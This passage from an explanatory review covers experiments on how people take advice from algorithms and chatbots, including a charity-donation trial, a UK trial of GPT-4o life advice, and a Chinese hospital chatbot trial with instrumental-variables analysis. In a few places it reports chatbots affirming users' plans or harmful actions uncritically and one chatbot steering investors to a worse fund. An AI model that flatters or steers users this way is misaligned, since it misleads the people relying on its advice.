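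Two further experiments found limits to this preference. In one, which used the airline task, 88% of people chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Overconfidence therefore explains some of the apparent distrust of algorithms. In the other, 70 national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary people, who gave it more weight.

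People who preferred the algorithm's advice still gave it too little weight. In another experiment, Logg and colleagues told some people that the advice came from one earlier participant, and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 of them. People gave the single participant's advice a weight of 0.24, where the ideal is 0.5. They gave the algorithm's advice more weight, 0.34, but fell further short of the ideal, which is close to 1 because the average of 314 guesses is so much better than a single guess.

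### Language models as advisers

Unlike these formulas, a language model can give reasons and answer questions. In an early test, *Taking Advice from ChatGPT* (Zhang, 2023), 118 students answered 2,828 multiple-choice questions with advice from a GPT model. The weight they gave the advice did not depend significantly on whether it came with a written justification, whether it was labelled as coming from an "AI chatbot" or a human "expert", or whether it was correct. The last result is more worrying, since it suggests that the students couldn't tell good advice from bad.

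Fraunhofer AISEC's *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers* summarises a laboratory experiment that ran into 2025. Students estimated how much of a partly AI-generated news article a human had written. After seeing an estimate from GPT-4, fellow students or linguistic experts, they could revise their own. They gave more weight to GPT-4 than to their peers. How much their accuracy improved depended on the quality of the advice, whatever its source. In early sessions, students also relied on GPT-4 more than on the experts, but in the 2025 sessions, held under consistent conditions, they relied more on the experts. Reversals like this are a good reason to run all the arms of a trial at the same time, as the kitchen researchers did.

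### Splitting a prize with a malaria charity

There is no correct amount to give to charity, so an adviser can't win people over by being accurate. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on this kind of decision. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. The researchers promised to carry out the winner's decision with real money. They randomly assigned people to discuss the decision in a live text chat with either ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or to decide without advice. The final sample was 572 people, of whom about 420 made a donation decision and the rest served as human advisers.

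| Arm | Average gift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI adviser | £25.8 | £21.9 to £29.7 |
| Human adviser | £28.3 | £24.5 to £32.2 |
| No adviser | £30.4 | £26.2 to £34.5 |

People rated the AI well above the human advisers on a seven-point scale, at 5.64 against 4.35 for trustworthiness and 5.82 against 4.45 for rationality. They also found its advice much more convincing. These gaps are close to a standard deviation, which is very large for this kind of study. But the gap in how much people said the advice had changed their minds was less than a third of that size, and the gifts did not differ significantly between any two arms. From the ratings alone, a researcher would have expected the AI to affect the gifts much more than the human advisers did. Luettgau and colleagues found that many people say they follow a chatbot's personal advice, but here following it could cost them money.

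#### Was there really no effect?

The paper's title states that neither kind of advice changes behaviour. The data don't establish that. People with AI advice gave £4.6 less than people with none, and the published test statistic, t, is −1.59. Since t is the difference divided by its standard error, the standard error is 4.6 / 1.59, or about £2.9. A 95% interval extends about 1.97 standard errors either way:

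−4.6 ± 1.97 × 2.9 = −£10.3 to +£1.1

The data are therefore consistent with anything from a cut of about a third in the average gift to a rise of about 4%. A cut that large would matter a great deal to a charity whose donors asked chatbots what to give. The same calculation gives a range of about −£8 to +£4 for human advice compared with no advice, and about −£8 to +£3 for AI advice compared with human advice.

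Maier and colleagues also report a Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. The results comparing AI advice with no advice were 2.37 times as likely if the advice had no effect as under an alternative that allowed for a range of effects, which is weak evidence that the advice had no effect. If the true difference were £4.6, a trial would need roughly 425 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting it, about three times as many as this one had.

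A few people can also shift an average like this. Two people in the AI arm cut their planned gifts by £96 and £73 after the chat. If both had kept to their plans, the arm's average would have been about £1.20 higher, which is a quarter of the gap between the AI arm and the control group.

#### The first preference

Before the chat, the researchers asked people in the two advised arms for a first, non-binding preference, while the control group went straight to a final decision. The £4.6 gap therefore combines the effect of the AI's advice with the effect of stating a preference first. Rader and colleagues' work on estimates suggests that the second effect could matter. Someone who has typed £20 may feel bound by it, or may treat the chat as an invitation to reconsider. The comparison between AI and human advice doesn't have this problem, since both groups stated a preference.

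Asking the control group for a first preference too would have made the trial more precise. In the advised arms, the first preference accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in final gifts. If it had predicted the control group's gifts equally well, adjusting for it could have narrowed the interval for the effect of AI advice compared with no advice by over 40%. But the control group would then no longer have been deciding as people normally do. Asking only half of the control group would have shown how much the question itself affects gifts.

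#### Human advisers as a control

Everyone in the AI arm knew they were talking to an AI, but only 64% of the human arm believed they were talking to a person, even though the researchers had told everyone that the study involved no deception. For about a third of the human arm, the trial therefore compared an AI with what they took to be another AI. Maier and colleagues repeated the analysis with only those who believed their adviser was human and again found no difference in gifts. But belief wasn't randomised, and people were probably more likely to believe if their adviser wrote in a lively or obviously human way, so this analysis may compare the AI with an unusual set of human advisers. Randomising the label separately from the adviser, as Logg and colleagues did when the advice was a single number, would solve this, but in a live chat it would mean lying to some participants.

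The human advisers were also a weak comparison. They were other participants with no special knowledge of charities, and they wrote an average of 65 words per conversation, compared with the AI's 525. Only a third of them suggested an amount, while the AI did so 64% of the time. The ratings show that people preferred ChatGPT-5.5 to these advisers, but they might not have preferred it to a well-informed friend.

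#### Why a trusted adviser might change so little

A possible explanation is that an adviser who approves of a person's plan earns good ratings but gives the person no reason to change it. The AI endorsed the person's plan in 87% of conversations and never openly challenged it, while human advisers endorsed the plan in 47% and challenged it in 3%. People who felt their adviser agreed with them also tended to see that adviser as less manipulative.

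The AI also adapted its suggestions to the person. When the researchers put the donation decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversation, its suggestions averaged £36.7, close to the human advisers' average of £35.9. Someone who had only tested the model on its own would have expected it to urge people to give everything away.

A chatbot that promotes one option can change which investment people choose. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people choosing it by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when people learned that it came from a bank with an interest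 in their choice. Human advisers with a financial incentive to steer people had significantly less effect. In the donation experiment, by contrast, the AI's instructions included no target amount, and most people already had an amount in mind.

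## Personal advice from a chatbot: high compliance without lasting benefit

In the donation experiment, people decided within minutes of getting advice, and the researchers recorded what they did. Advice about poor sleep, a bad manager or a strained marriage takes longer to act on, and researchers can't watch people follow it. Luettgau and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, tested this kind of advice in July 2025 and published the results that November. They had participants talk to GPT-4o once, then asked them two to three weeks later whether they had followed its advice and how they were doing.

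### Eight kinds of advice and a chat about hobbies

The trial had 2,302 participants, broadly representative of UK adults. Each chose one topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping. The researchers then randomly assigned everyone to one of nine arms for a 20-minute text conversation.

In eight of the arms, with about 2,050 people in all, GPT-4o discussed a personal problem. These arms covered every combination of three choices:

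- **Safety:** the model had either minimal safety instructions or detailed ones, which told it to stick to evidence-based advice and refer people to experts where necessary.
- **Actionability:** the model's instructions asked either for any advice a good friend might give, or for specific steps of the kind a counsellor or doctor would suggest.
- **Personalisation:** the model either had or lacked the participant's demographic details, questionnaire scores and answers about the problem.

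Each choice divides the eight arms in half, so the researchers could test each one by comparing about 1,000 people with another 1,000.

In the ninth arm, about 250 people talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. The model's instructions gave it the topic and told it to engage with the user for 20 minutes, without mentioning problems, therapy or advice. This arm is an active control, in which people do something similar to the treatment without the part being tested.

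A second AI model checked GPT-4o's messages before participants saw them, and any that it flagged as harmful had to be rewritten. The researchers later judged that 0.09% of all messages were potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people would have seen at least one of these. The trial therefore tested GPT-4o with a safeguard that ordinary users didn't have. About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up, with no sign that dropout differed between the arms.

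### What 75% compliance means

At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice arms said they had followed the advice. The paper's abstract gives this figure without the control group's, and Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice* passed it on to a wider public. But 59.5% of the hobby group also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The difference is 16 points, with a 95% interval of 10 to 22. (The intervals in this trial are Bayesian. If the statistical model and its starting assumptions are right, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies inside.)

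The hobby group had advice to follow because GPT-4o offers suggestions even when nobody asks for them. Luettgau and colleagues used another AI model to count these suggestions, including messages such as "Here are some games you might enjoy". It found about 0.4 per chatbot message in the hobby conversations, and about 0.5 more per message in the advice arms.

The 16-point difference therefore doesn't measure the advice's influence. Suppose GPT-4o told someone to go to bed earlier. To measure its influence, the researchers would need to know how many similar people went to bed earlier without that suggestion. Instead, they asked the hobby group whether they had followed suggestions about their hobbies. The 59.5% shows how often people say yes to that question after a casual chat. This makes the 75.6% look much less remarkable, but the influence of the personal advice could be larger or smaller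 than 16 points.

The number of suggestions also matters. People gave one answer about the whole conversation, so someone who heard ten suggestions and tried one could truthfully say they had followed the advice. People in the advice arms heard more than twice as many suggestions per message, so they had more chances to follow at least one. Within the trial, people whose conversations contained more advice were more likely to report following it, although the trial did not randomise the amount.

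#### Self-reported compliance

Participants in this study reported their own compliance, whereas in the kitchen game the researchers could observe it in players' moves. Participants may have misremembered whether they followed the advice, or said they had because it seemed the better answer. Some may also have wanted to appear consistent, because the researchers had asked them right after the chat whether they intended to follow the advice.

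A control group doesn't fully correct for over-reporting. Suppose that in every arm, 40% of the people who hadn't followed the advice said they had. The true rates would then be about 59% in the advice arms and 33% in the hobby arm, a gap of 27 points instead of the reported 16. So over-reporting at the same rate in both groups makes the gap look smaller than it is. But people may be more embarrassed to admit that they ignored advice about their health than that they never tried a new board game. In that case, the true gap could be smaller than 16 points.

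The same caution applies to the finding that most worried the researchers, which was that people were no less likely to follow advice when more was at stake. Reported compliance stayed above 60% even for advice that an AI grader rated as high-stakes, meaning consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming. Among people who described their problem as very severe, 62% said they had followed the advice. Someone advised to leave a job might say yes after only updating a CV, and the follow-up question wouldn't distinguish that from resigning.

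#### Personalisation

Of the three features the researchers varied, only personalisation made a clear difference to compliance, raising the reported rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The interval for this 4-point effect runs from 0.2 to 8 points, so the true effect could be close to zero. The researchers tested seven effects in total, one for each feature and one for each possible interaction between them. If none were real, there would still be roughly a 30% chance that at least one interval would exclude zero.

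The personalised model gave suggestions at the same rate, so the effect, if it is real, didn't come from giving more advice. Luettgau and colleagues think the advice fit people's circumstances better. They also suggest the effect could be larger in commercial chatbots, which can draw on hundreds of past conversations.

### Well-being

The researchers measured well-being before the chat, right after it and at the follow-up. They combined 90 questionnaire items, on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and physical symptoms, into a single score. One point is roughly one standard deviation. The table shows differences in how much scores had changed since before the chat, with 95% intervals.

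| Comparison | Right after the chat | Two to three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| All advice arms, compared with hobby arm | −0.09 (−0.15 to −0.03) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04) |
| Personalised advice, compared with hobby arm | −0.07 (−0.13 to −0.01) | 0.00 (−0.06 to 0.06) |
| Followers, compared with non-followers, in the advice arms | 0.05 (0.01 to 0.09) | 0.11 (0.06 to 0.15) |
| Followers, compared with non-followers, in the hobby arm | 0.13 (0.03 to 0.24) | 0.17 (0.06 to 0.28) |

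Only the first two rows compare randomly assigned groups. Right after the chat, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues say in the abstract that advice temporarily reduced well-being, but the difference could also arise because talking about a hobby cheers people up. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that the hobby chat did temporarily make people feel better.

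By the follow-up, the difference had almost disappeared. This estimate is fairly precise, unlike the one from the donation experiment, where the data fit both no effect and a large one. Any lasting advantage of the advice over a chat about hobbies was probably no more than 0.04 standard deviations, which is very small. At the follow-up, people given personalised advice were 0.05 points better off than those given advice without personal information, but no better off than the hobby group.

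An average near zero could hide serious harm to a few people, so the researchers also counted the participants whose depression or anxiety had clearly worsened. About 6% to 8% had worsened, and the rates were similar in every arm. Without a control group, a reader might have blamed the advice for these cases.

### Why comparing followers with non-followers misleads

The lower half of the table shows that people who said they had followed the advice gained more than people who hadn't. They also gave higher ratings, by about one point out of five, when asked "Did the advice you followed make you feel better?" These differences don't necessarily mean that GPT-4o's advice works if people take it.

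But as with the walkers in the back-pain example, people weren't randomly assigned to follow the advice. Someone ready to make changes in their life may be more likely to follow advice and more likely to feel better anyway. The researchers found that followers tended to be younger and more experienced with chatbots than non-followers, and were more likely to be religious. They may also have differed in optimism, energy or how readily they gave positive answers. Another problem is that the rating asks about "the advice you followed", and people who had followed none could hardly give it a high score.

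The hobby arm makes these explanations more plausible. Participants there who followed their advice also rated it one point higher than those who did not, and their advantage in well-being was at least as large as in the advice arms. If following advice about health, work and relationships were especially beneficial, the advantage should have been larger in the advice arms.

Followers had already gained more than non-followers right after the chat, before anyone could have followed the advice, so following it can't explain this early gap. In the hobby arm, the early gap was 0.13 points, most of the 0.17 found at the follow-up. Perhaps people who enjoyed the conversation were more likely to follow the advice later.

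None of this proves that following the advice was useless. Suppose that the follow-up gaps in the table were entirely due to following advice, and that the conversations had no other lasting effect. The expected difference between the advice arms and the hobby arm would then be

0.756 × 0.11 − 0.595 × 0.17 ≈ −0.02

which is what the trial found. If following advice had no effect at all, the expected difference would be zero, which also fits the data. Since most people in both groups said they had followed some advice, comparing the groups reveals little about what following it does. The hospital trial described in the next section uses random offers to estimate the effect of use, but applying that method here would require a control group that got no advice.

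### What "no benefit" can mean

In the trial, one conversation with this version of GPT-4o about a personal problem was no better for lasting well-being than one about a hobby. This finding is narrower than the claim in the paper's full title that following advice from AI "does not improve" well-being.

Because the hobby chatbot also gave advice, the two kinds of conversation may have helped equally. Suggesting a walking group to someone who likes walking could improve their mood as much as suggesting it to someone who is lonely. The comparison also leaves out any effects of friendly conversation, which matter to someone deciding whether to talk to a chatbot at all.

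The trial had no arm without a chatbot, so it could not show directly whether talking to GPT-4o helped in either form. Well-being in both groups was roughly back to its starting level by the follow-up, which suggests that neither conversation had a lasting effect, unless well-being would have changed over those weeks anyway.

If many people exaggerated their compliance, the trial may have found no benefit because few of them really tried the advice. One 20-minute conversation may also be too little to shift a score that covers sleep, work and social life, particularly in people whose problems were mostly fairly minor. Advice might fix the problem someone asked about but barely change their total score.

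The participants also talked to an AI because a study paid them to, whereas people outside a trial choose to. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, tested how much this choice matters. Participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had said they would rather talk to an AI. The Security Institute's trial may therefore understate what people gain when they choose to talk to a chatbot, although Shi and colleagues measured how people rated a five-minute conversation, not their later well-being.

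Models released after GPT-4o, which dates from May 2024, are far more capable but don't necessarily give better personal advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular Reddit replies, but preferred GPT-4o to GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

A well-being score can also miss harm, because someone who comes away from a chatbot convinced that a quarrel was entirely their partner's fault may feel fine. Stanford (2026) summarises experiments in which chatbots affirmed users' actions in personal conflicts, even when those actions were harmful or illegal. Users became less empathetic and more certain that they were right, yet still preferred the agreeable AI.

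### Personalised advice over five days

Later trials had participants talk to a chatbot more than once. The most direct test of personalisation is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026), a Google DeepMind study. It analysed data from 992 people who had discussed their relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The control group's model had no memory of earlier sessions. A second group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long survey.

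Personalisation at first made people less willing to take advice. After each session, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they would act on that day's advice. After the first session, the memory group scored 0.34 points below the control group, and the survey group 0.39 points below. Willingness then rose in all three groups, fastest in the survey group. In the model fitted by Akbulut and colleagues, the gap had shrunk by the fifth day to about 0.26 points for the memory group and 0.19 for the survey group.

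Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when a chatbot seems to know them too soon. That can't explain the memory group's result, because its model had no memories to use on the first day. They acknowledge in a footnote that the difference may come from the personalised models' instructions. These were longer than the control model's and included, for example, directions to match the user's tone and avoid catastrophising, which the control model didn't get. The study therefore tested personal information and a different style of conversation together.

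The two studies measured different things, so the result does not necessarily contradict the 4-point increase in the Security Institute's trial. Akbulut and colleagues asked people what they would do but did not check whether they did it. They did not measure well-being, and their analysis of willingness was exploratory. Neither trial gives strong evidence about whether personalisation makes people act on advice.

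The DeepMind study also gives a reason for caution about self-reports. The three groups gave similar answers when asked how intimate their conversations were and how much they had disclosed. In the chat logs, however, the number of personal details shared rose faster in the memory group than in the control group. People may have revealed more without noticing, or the extra details may not have been very intimate.

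### A month of conversations

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a much longer trial, run by a team that included several researchers who had worked on the Security Institute's trial. The team asked 2,028 UK adults to talk to versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions warm and eager for a relationship and others cold and formal. They also randomised whether people discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model could see past chats.

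Warmer versions slightly improved people's mood during the conversations, but this effect faded over the month. By the end, warmth had made no detectable difference to emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, interval −0.05 to 0.05). Access to past chats also made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that a longer memory would give personalisation a large benefit. At the end of the month, emotional health was slightly worse (by 0.06 standard deviations, interval 0.01 to 0.11) among people who had discussed emotional topics than among people who had discussed policy.

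This again compares two kinds of conversation with a chatbot, so it can't show whether emotional conversations did harm. Kirk and colleagues therefore looked at another 1,506 people, who had only one conversation and returned a month later. The policy group had improved relative to these people, while the emotional group was about the same. This suggests that emotional conversations didn't help but did no harm either. However, people weren't randomly assigned to one study or the other, so this evidence is weaker than the rest.

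The researchers also checked one self-report against behaviour. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Those who did had reported much more sadness at parting from it, which supports the questionnaire's validity. But warmer versions clearly raised reported sadness without significantly changing the share of people who said goodbye, so the two measures, used separately, would have led to different conclusions about attachment.

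### Chatbots built for mental health

General-purpose chatbots may do less for well-being than systems designed to improve it. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) randomised students' access to Flourish, an app built for this purpose. Being offered the app slightly increased positive mood and belonging and slightly reduced loneliness. The standardised effects on loneliness and belonging were only 0.03 and 0.04 in size, with p-values of 0.04 and 0.03, which is modest evidence when a study tests several outcomes. Kuta and colleagues (2026) tested an AI therapy chatbot and found no significant difference from the control group in depression or anxiety, though they thought a larger and longer trial might find one.

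Studies without a randomised control can't settle whether chatbot advice benefits people, however many participants they include. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) measured 1,284 new users of a mental-health chatbot called Ash at the start and after four weeks. People often seek help when they feel unusually bad, and many would feel better a month later without that help.

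Researchers could make the opposite error with people who use chatbots for company, and attribute low well-being to the chatbot when it has another cause. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, for about a year, and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being. That may only be because lonely people are more likely to keep using a companion. Only 439 of the 1,182 original participants answered the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but no adjustment can guarantee that those who left were like those who stayed.

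## Hospital patients offered a chatbot: the offer and the use

Luettgau and colleagues paid people to talk to a chatbot. In the hospital trial by Chen and colleagues, the patients had only booked a doctor's appointment, and 83% of those offered a chatbot never used it. The researchers had to infer the chatbot's effect on the other 17% from the results of everyone who was offered it.

The trial ran from 2 June to 3 July 2025 at a large public hospital in Sichuan, China. Most patients came from the countryside, and 44% were farmers. They book specialists without seeing a family doctor first, and a consultation lasts about nine minutes, which leaves little time for questions. After booking online, on average a day before the visit, patients in the offered group received a personal link to a chatbot. It was a large language model that a start-up had adapted for healthcare, and patients could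 describe their symptoms to it and ask about causes, tests and medicines. The hospital sent them a separate message encouraging them to use it.

### Randomising doctors, then patients

The researchers first randomly assigned 117 of the 179 doctors to an "exposed" group and the other 62 to an "unexposed" group. Then, for each online appointment with an exposed doctor, they randomised whether the patient would be offered the chatbot.

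| Group | Doctor | Offered the chatbot? | Completed visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offered | Exposed | Yes | 5,828 |
| Control | Exposed | No | 5,838 |
| Unexposed | Unexposed | No | 6,010 |

The main comparison is between offered and control patients who saw the same doctor, so differences between doctors' habits can't explain the result.

The unexposed group makes it possible to detect spillovers, which happen when advice to one patient changes how a doctor treats another. A doctor who keeps seeing patients with doubts about antibiotics might start prescribing fewer to everyone, including control patients. Comparing control patients with offered patients would then understate the chatbot's effect. Neither control nor unexposed patients had the chatbot, so a difference between those two groups would be a sign of spillovers. Chen and colleagues found no significant difference. They also found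 that exposed doctors treated patients no differently from unexposed doctors after the trial.

However, the exposed doctors saw few patients who had used the chatbot. Patients had used it before only about 9% of these doctors' online appointments, and the trial left out walk-in patients, who make up about a third of all visits. Doctors might well change their habits if half their patients arrived with AI advice.

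Advice could also carry over from one visit to the next, because the trial randomised appointments rather than patients. A patient offered the chatbot for one visit could be in the control group for another and still remember its advice. When the researchers counted only each patient's first visit during the trial, the fall in prescriptions shrank from 4.6 to 3.7 percentage points and the rise in testing grew from 2.7 to 3.6, so the main results don't depend on repeat visits. The effect on testing may have lasted longer than the offer itself. From October to December, long after their links had expired, patients who had been offered the chatbot for their first visit were 1.6 points more likely to have a test at a visit (95% interval about −0.2 to 3.4), but the difference in prescribing had disappeared.

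### What the chatbot advised

Chen and colleagues analysed 1,192 exchanges, each a patient's message and the chatbot's reply. About four in five conversations ended after one exchange. Most patients described their symptoms and asked what was wrong. Only 11% of patients' messages mentioned ordinary medicines and 9% mentioned tests, but the chatbot mentioned each in nearly 60% of its replies. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify whether a reply recommended a test or treatment, and whether it included a caution.

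| Topic | Share of replies mentioning it | Of these, recommended without caution | Of these, included a caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tests | 58% | 95% | 3% |
| Ordinary medicines | 59% | 19% | 70% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine | 11% | 4% | 91% |
| Antibiotics | 18% | 8% | 88% |

Six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the same tendency when the researchers gave them patients' opening messages. They recommended tests without caution in 92% to 99% of mentions, and medicines in 10% to 56%.

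Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern largely to developers' fear of legal liability. A developer may be blamed if its chatbot recommends a drug that harms someone, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. The large differences between models suggest that design choices affect how cautious a model is about medicines. But a doctor who couldn't examine the patient might also suggest a test before a drug, so the pattern alone doesn't show that developers were motivated by liability.

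### From the effect of the offer to the effect on users

Doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction as the advice. The table gives changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

| Outcome of the visit | Average rate | Effect of the offer | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prescription | 87% | −4.6 (−5.8 to −3.4) | −27 (−34 to −19) |
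| Traditional Chinese medicine | 18% | −2.2 (−3.6 to −0.8) | −13 (−21 to −5) |
| Antibiotics | 13% | −1.5 (−2.7 to −0.3) | −9 (−16 to −2) |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 (1.1 to 4.3) | +16 (7 to 25) |
| Return within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 (−2.6 to 0.2) | −7 (−15 to 1) |

The last column comes from a division. Out of every 100 visits with an offer, patients used the chatbot before 17. The offer reduced the number of visits ending in a prescription by 4.6 per 100. If it made no difference to the 83 patients who ignored the chatbot, the whole reduction must have come from the 17 who used it:

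effect on users = effect of the offer / take-up = −4.6 / 0.17 ≈ −27 points

For testing, the same calculation gives 2.7 / 0.17, or about +16 points.

Statisticians call this an instrumental-variables estimate, with the random offer as the instrument. The result is a local average treatment effect, "local" because it applies only to people whose use depends on the offer. Angrist and Imbens (1995), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, showed that a random offer isn't enough to identify such an effect without a further condition on how people respond to it. There are four possible responses:

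| Type of person | Uses the tool if offered it? | Uses it if not offered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Uses it only if offered ("complier") | Yes | No |
| Never uses it ("never-taker") | No | No |
| Always uses it ("always-taker") | Yes | Yes |
| Does the opposite of the offer ("defier") | No | Yes |

No one can observe how the same patient would act both with and without an offer. But if there are no defiers, the shares of the other types follow from the rates of use in each group, as *Informative inference on the average treatment effect with instrumental variables* (2026) explains. Anyone who uses the tool without an offer must then be an always-taker, and anyone who ignores an offer must be a never-taker. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect* gives an example where 90% of the treatment group and 10% of the control group take a treatment. That makes 10% always-takers,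 10% never-takers and 80% compliers, so the correct divisor is 0.8, not 0.9. In the hospital, control patients had no link, so there were no always-takers and the divisor is the take-up rate, 0.17.

Dividing the effect per offer by the share of patients who used the chatbot increases the estimate and its margin of error by the same factor. The evidence for seven fewer return visits per 100 users is therefore as weak as the evidence for 1.2 fewer per 100 offers.

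### Does the offer act only through use?

The division assumes that the offer affects people only if they use the chatbot, which economists call the exclusion restriction. Randomisation doesn't guarantee this, and *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) stresses that researchers have to argue for it case by case. *The Economics of Exclusion Restrictions in IV Models* (Jones, 2015) uses simple examples to show that the restriction is likely to fail for never-takers and always-takers in some common situations.

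There is a specific reason to doubt it in this trial. According to the registry entry, *Generative AI in Outpatient Healthcare* (Chen, 2025), patients in the offered group also got a prompt to learn about their condition and prepare for the visit. Someone could ignore the link but still look up a drug's side effects or write down questions for the doctor. Since there were about five non-users for every user, even a small effect on non-users would matter. If the prompt alone cut their prescriptions by 2 points, the effect on users would be

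(−4.6 + 0.83 × 2) / 0.17 ≈ −17 points

instead of −27.

Some of the trial's other results are also hard to explain by use alone. The chatbot mentioned traditional Chinese medicine in 11% of its replies, so it came up in at most 14% of conversations. The division implies that using the chatbot cut the share of visits ending in such a prescription by 13 points. For advice about traditional medicine to explain this drop, nearly everyone who read it would have to have gone without a prescription they would otherwise have received. General warnings about medicines may have contributed, and the interval includes a much smaller effect of 5 points.

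The results for different doctors raise the same doubt. Some doctors said in a survey that the medical knowledge patients bring from elsewhere is "very helpful". Among their patients, the offer cut prescriptions by about 10 percentage points and raised testing by about 9. If take-up was 17% here too, using the chatbot made a prescription about 61 points less likely and a test about 55 points more likely, usually after a single exchange. Take-up may have been higher among these patients, or chance may have exaggerated the effects in this small subgroup. The offer may also have changed what some non-users did, which would make the figures easier to believe.

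The hospital could have tested this by sending control patients the same encouragement to prepare, with a link to a page of ordinary health information. EGAP describes a similar design in a study of voting, where the treatment group got automated calls encouraging them to vote and a placebo group got calls about recycling. The researchers could then compare the people who answered the phone in each group. Comparing the hospital patients who opened each link would work only if the two links attracted the same kinds of people.

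None of these doubts affects the 4.6-point effect of the offer, which doesn't depend on how the offer worked.

### Could the offer put anyone off?

The division also assumes monotonicity, meaning that there are no defiers, people who use the chatbot less because of the offer. D'Haultfoeuille (2022) notes that this assumption is credible when the control group can't get the treatment, but may fail when a trial only encourages people to use something already available to them. It is safe for the hospital's own chatbot unless links reached control patients, because an offer can't reduce use among patients who would have no access without it.

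The assumption that the offer deters nobody from using AI is less safe if "use" means consulting any AI. A patient who had planned to ask another chatbot about an embarrassing symptom might see the hospital's link, start to worry about who reads such conversations, and ask no AI at all. Other patients might switch to the hospital's chatbot from another one. They would count as new users even though they would have had AI advice anyway, so the trial would understate the effect of AI advice compared with none. The unexposed doctors guessed that 16% of their patients had consulted AI before the visit. Their guesses may be far off, but some patients in the control group had probably received AI advice.

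### The patients who never used it

Even if both assumptions hold, the 27-point effect describes only the people who used the chatbot, who were more often young, male and employed. Some economists doubt that such an effect, called a local average treatment effect (LATE), is worth estimating. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) quotes Angus Deaton: "I find it hard to make any sense of the LATE". The article defends the estimate as a second-best option when people choose whether to use a treatment, and accepts that researchers would often prefer to know the effect on everyone.

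Deaton's objection has less force in this trial than in most. When a trial has always-takers, researchers can't tell which users the estimate describes. *A Generalized Approach to Power Analysis for Local Average Treatment Effects* (2016) explains that without always-takers, the estimate is the average effect on everyone who got the treatment. This trial has none, so its estimate describes the patients in the chatbot's logs.

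The estimate is a poor guide to what would happen if every patient used the chatbot. Chen and colleagues may be right that broad adoption could substantially change how much healthcare people use, but the trial has no data on how the other 83% would respond to the advice. Changing the offer would also change who uses the chatbot. If nurses helped older patients open the link, take-up would rise, and the new users might argue less with their doctors than the young men did.

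### What low take-up does to sample size

If everyone offered a tool uses it, the effect of the offer equals the effect on users. If only a fraction p uses it, the effect of the offer is only p times as large. Since a trial's margin of error shrinks with the square root of its size, detecting the smaller effect takes 1/p² times as many people. World Bank's *Power Calculations 101* gives the multiplier as 4 at 50% take-up and 100 at 10%. At the hospital's 17% it is

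1 / 0.17² ≈ 35

For comparison, giving students a ChatGPT account in the trial mentioned earlier raised use by 66 points, which makes the multiplier only 2.3.

Most of the extra people a trial needs when take-up is low never use the tool. J-PAL calculates that at 25% take-up, researchers have to offer a treatment to 16 times as many people as at full take-up and provide it to 4 times as many. At 17%, they have to offer it to 35 times as many and provide it to about 6 times as many.

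Suppose the hospital wanted an 80% chance of detecting that using the chatbot raises testing from 22% to 38%. If every patient offered the chatbot used it, about 125 patients in each group would be enough. At 17% take-up, the offer would raise testing only to 24.7%, and each group would need about 3,850 patients, or 31 times as many. The simple rule gives 35 times as many because it assumes that outcomes vary equally in both cases. The trial had over 5,800 visits in each group, so it could detect an effect of this size. The registry entry leaves the field for the smallest detectable effect blank.

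The inverse-square rule can understate a trial's chance of detecting an effect when the people the tool would affect most are also the most likely to use it. In an example from the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited*, a trial with 50% take-up has a 65% chance of detecting an effect if use is unrelated to benefit, and a 90% chance if the people who benefit most are always the first to use the tool. At 5% take-up, the chance is very low in both cases.

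Researchers can also reduce the problem by asking people in advance whether they want the tool and randomising only those who say yes. At this hospital, that design could have answered the question about users with far fewer patients, but it would not have measured the effect of offering the chatbot to everyone who books online.

### Using the chatbot, following its advice and obeying the doctor

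Researchers use "compliance" for three different things that happened in this trial. Economists use it for take-up, which here means opening the chatbot, so a patient who opened it counts as a complier even if they disagreed with everything it said.

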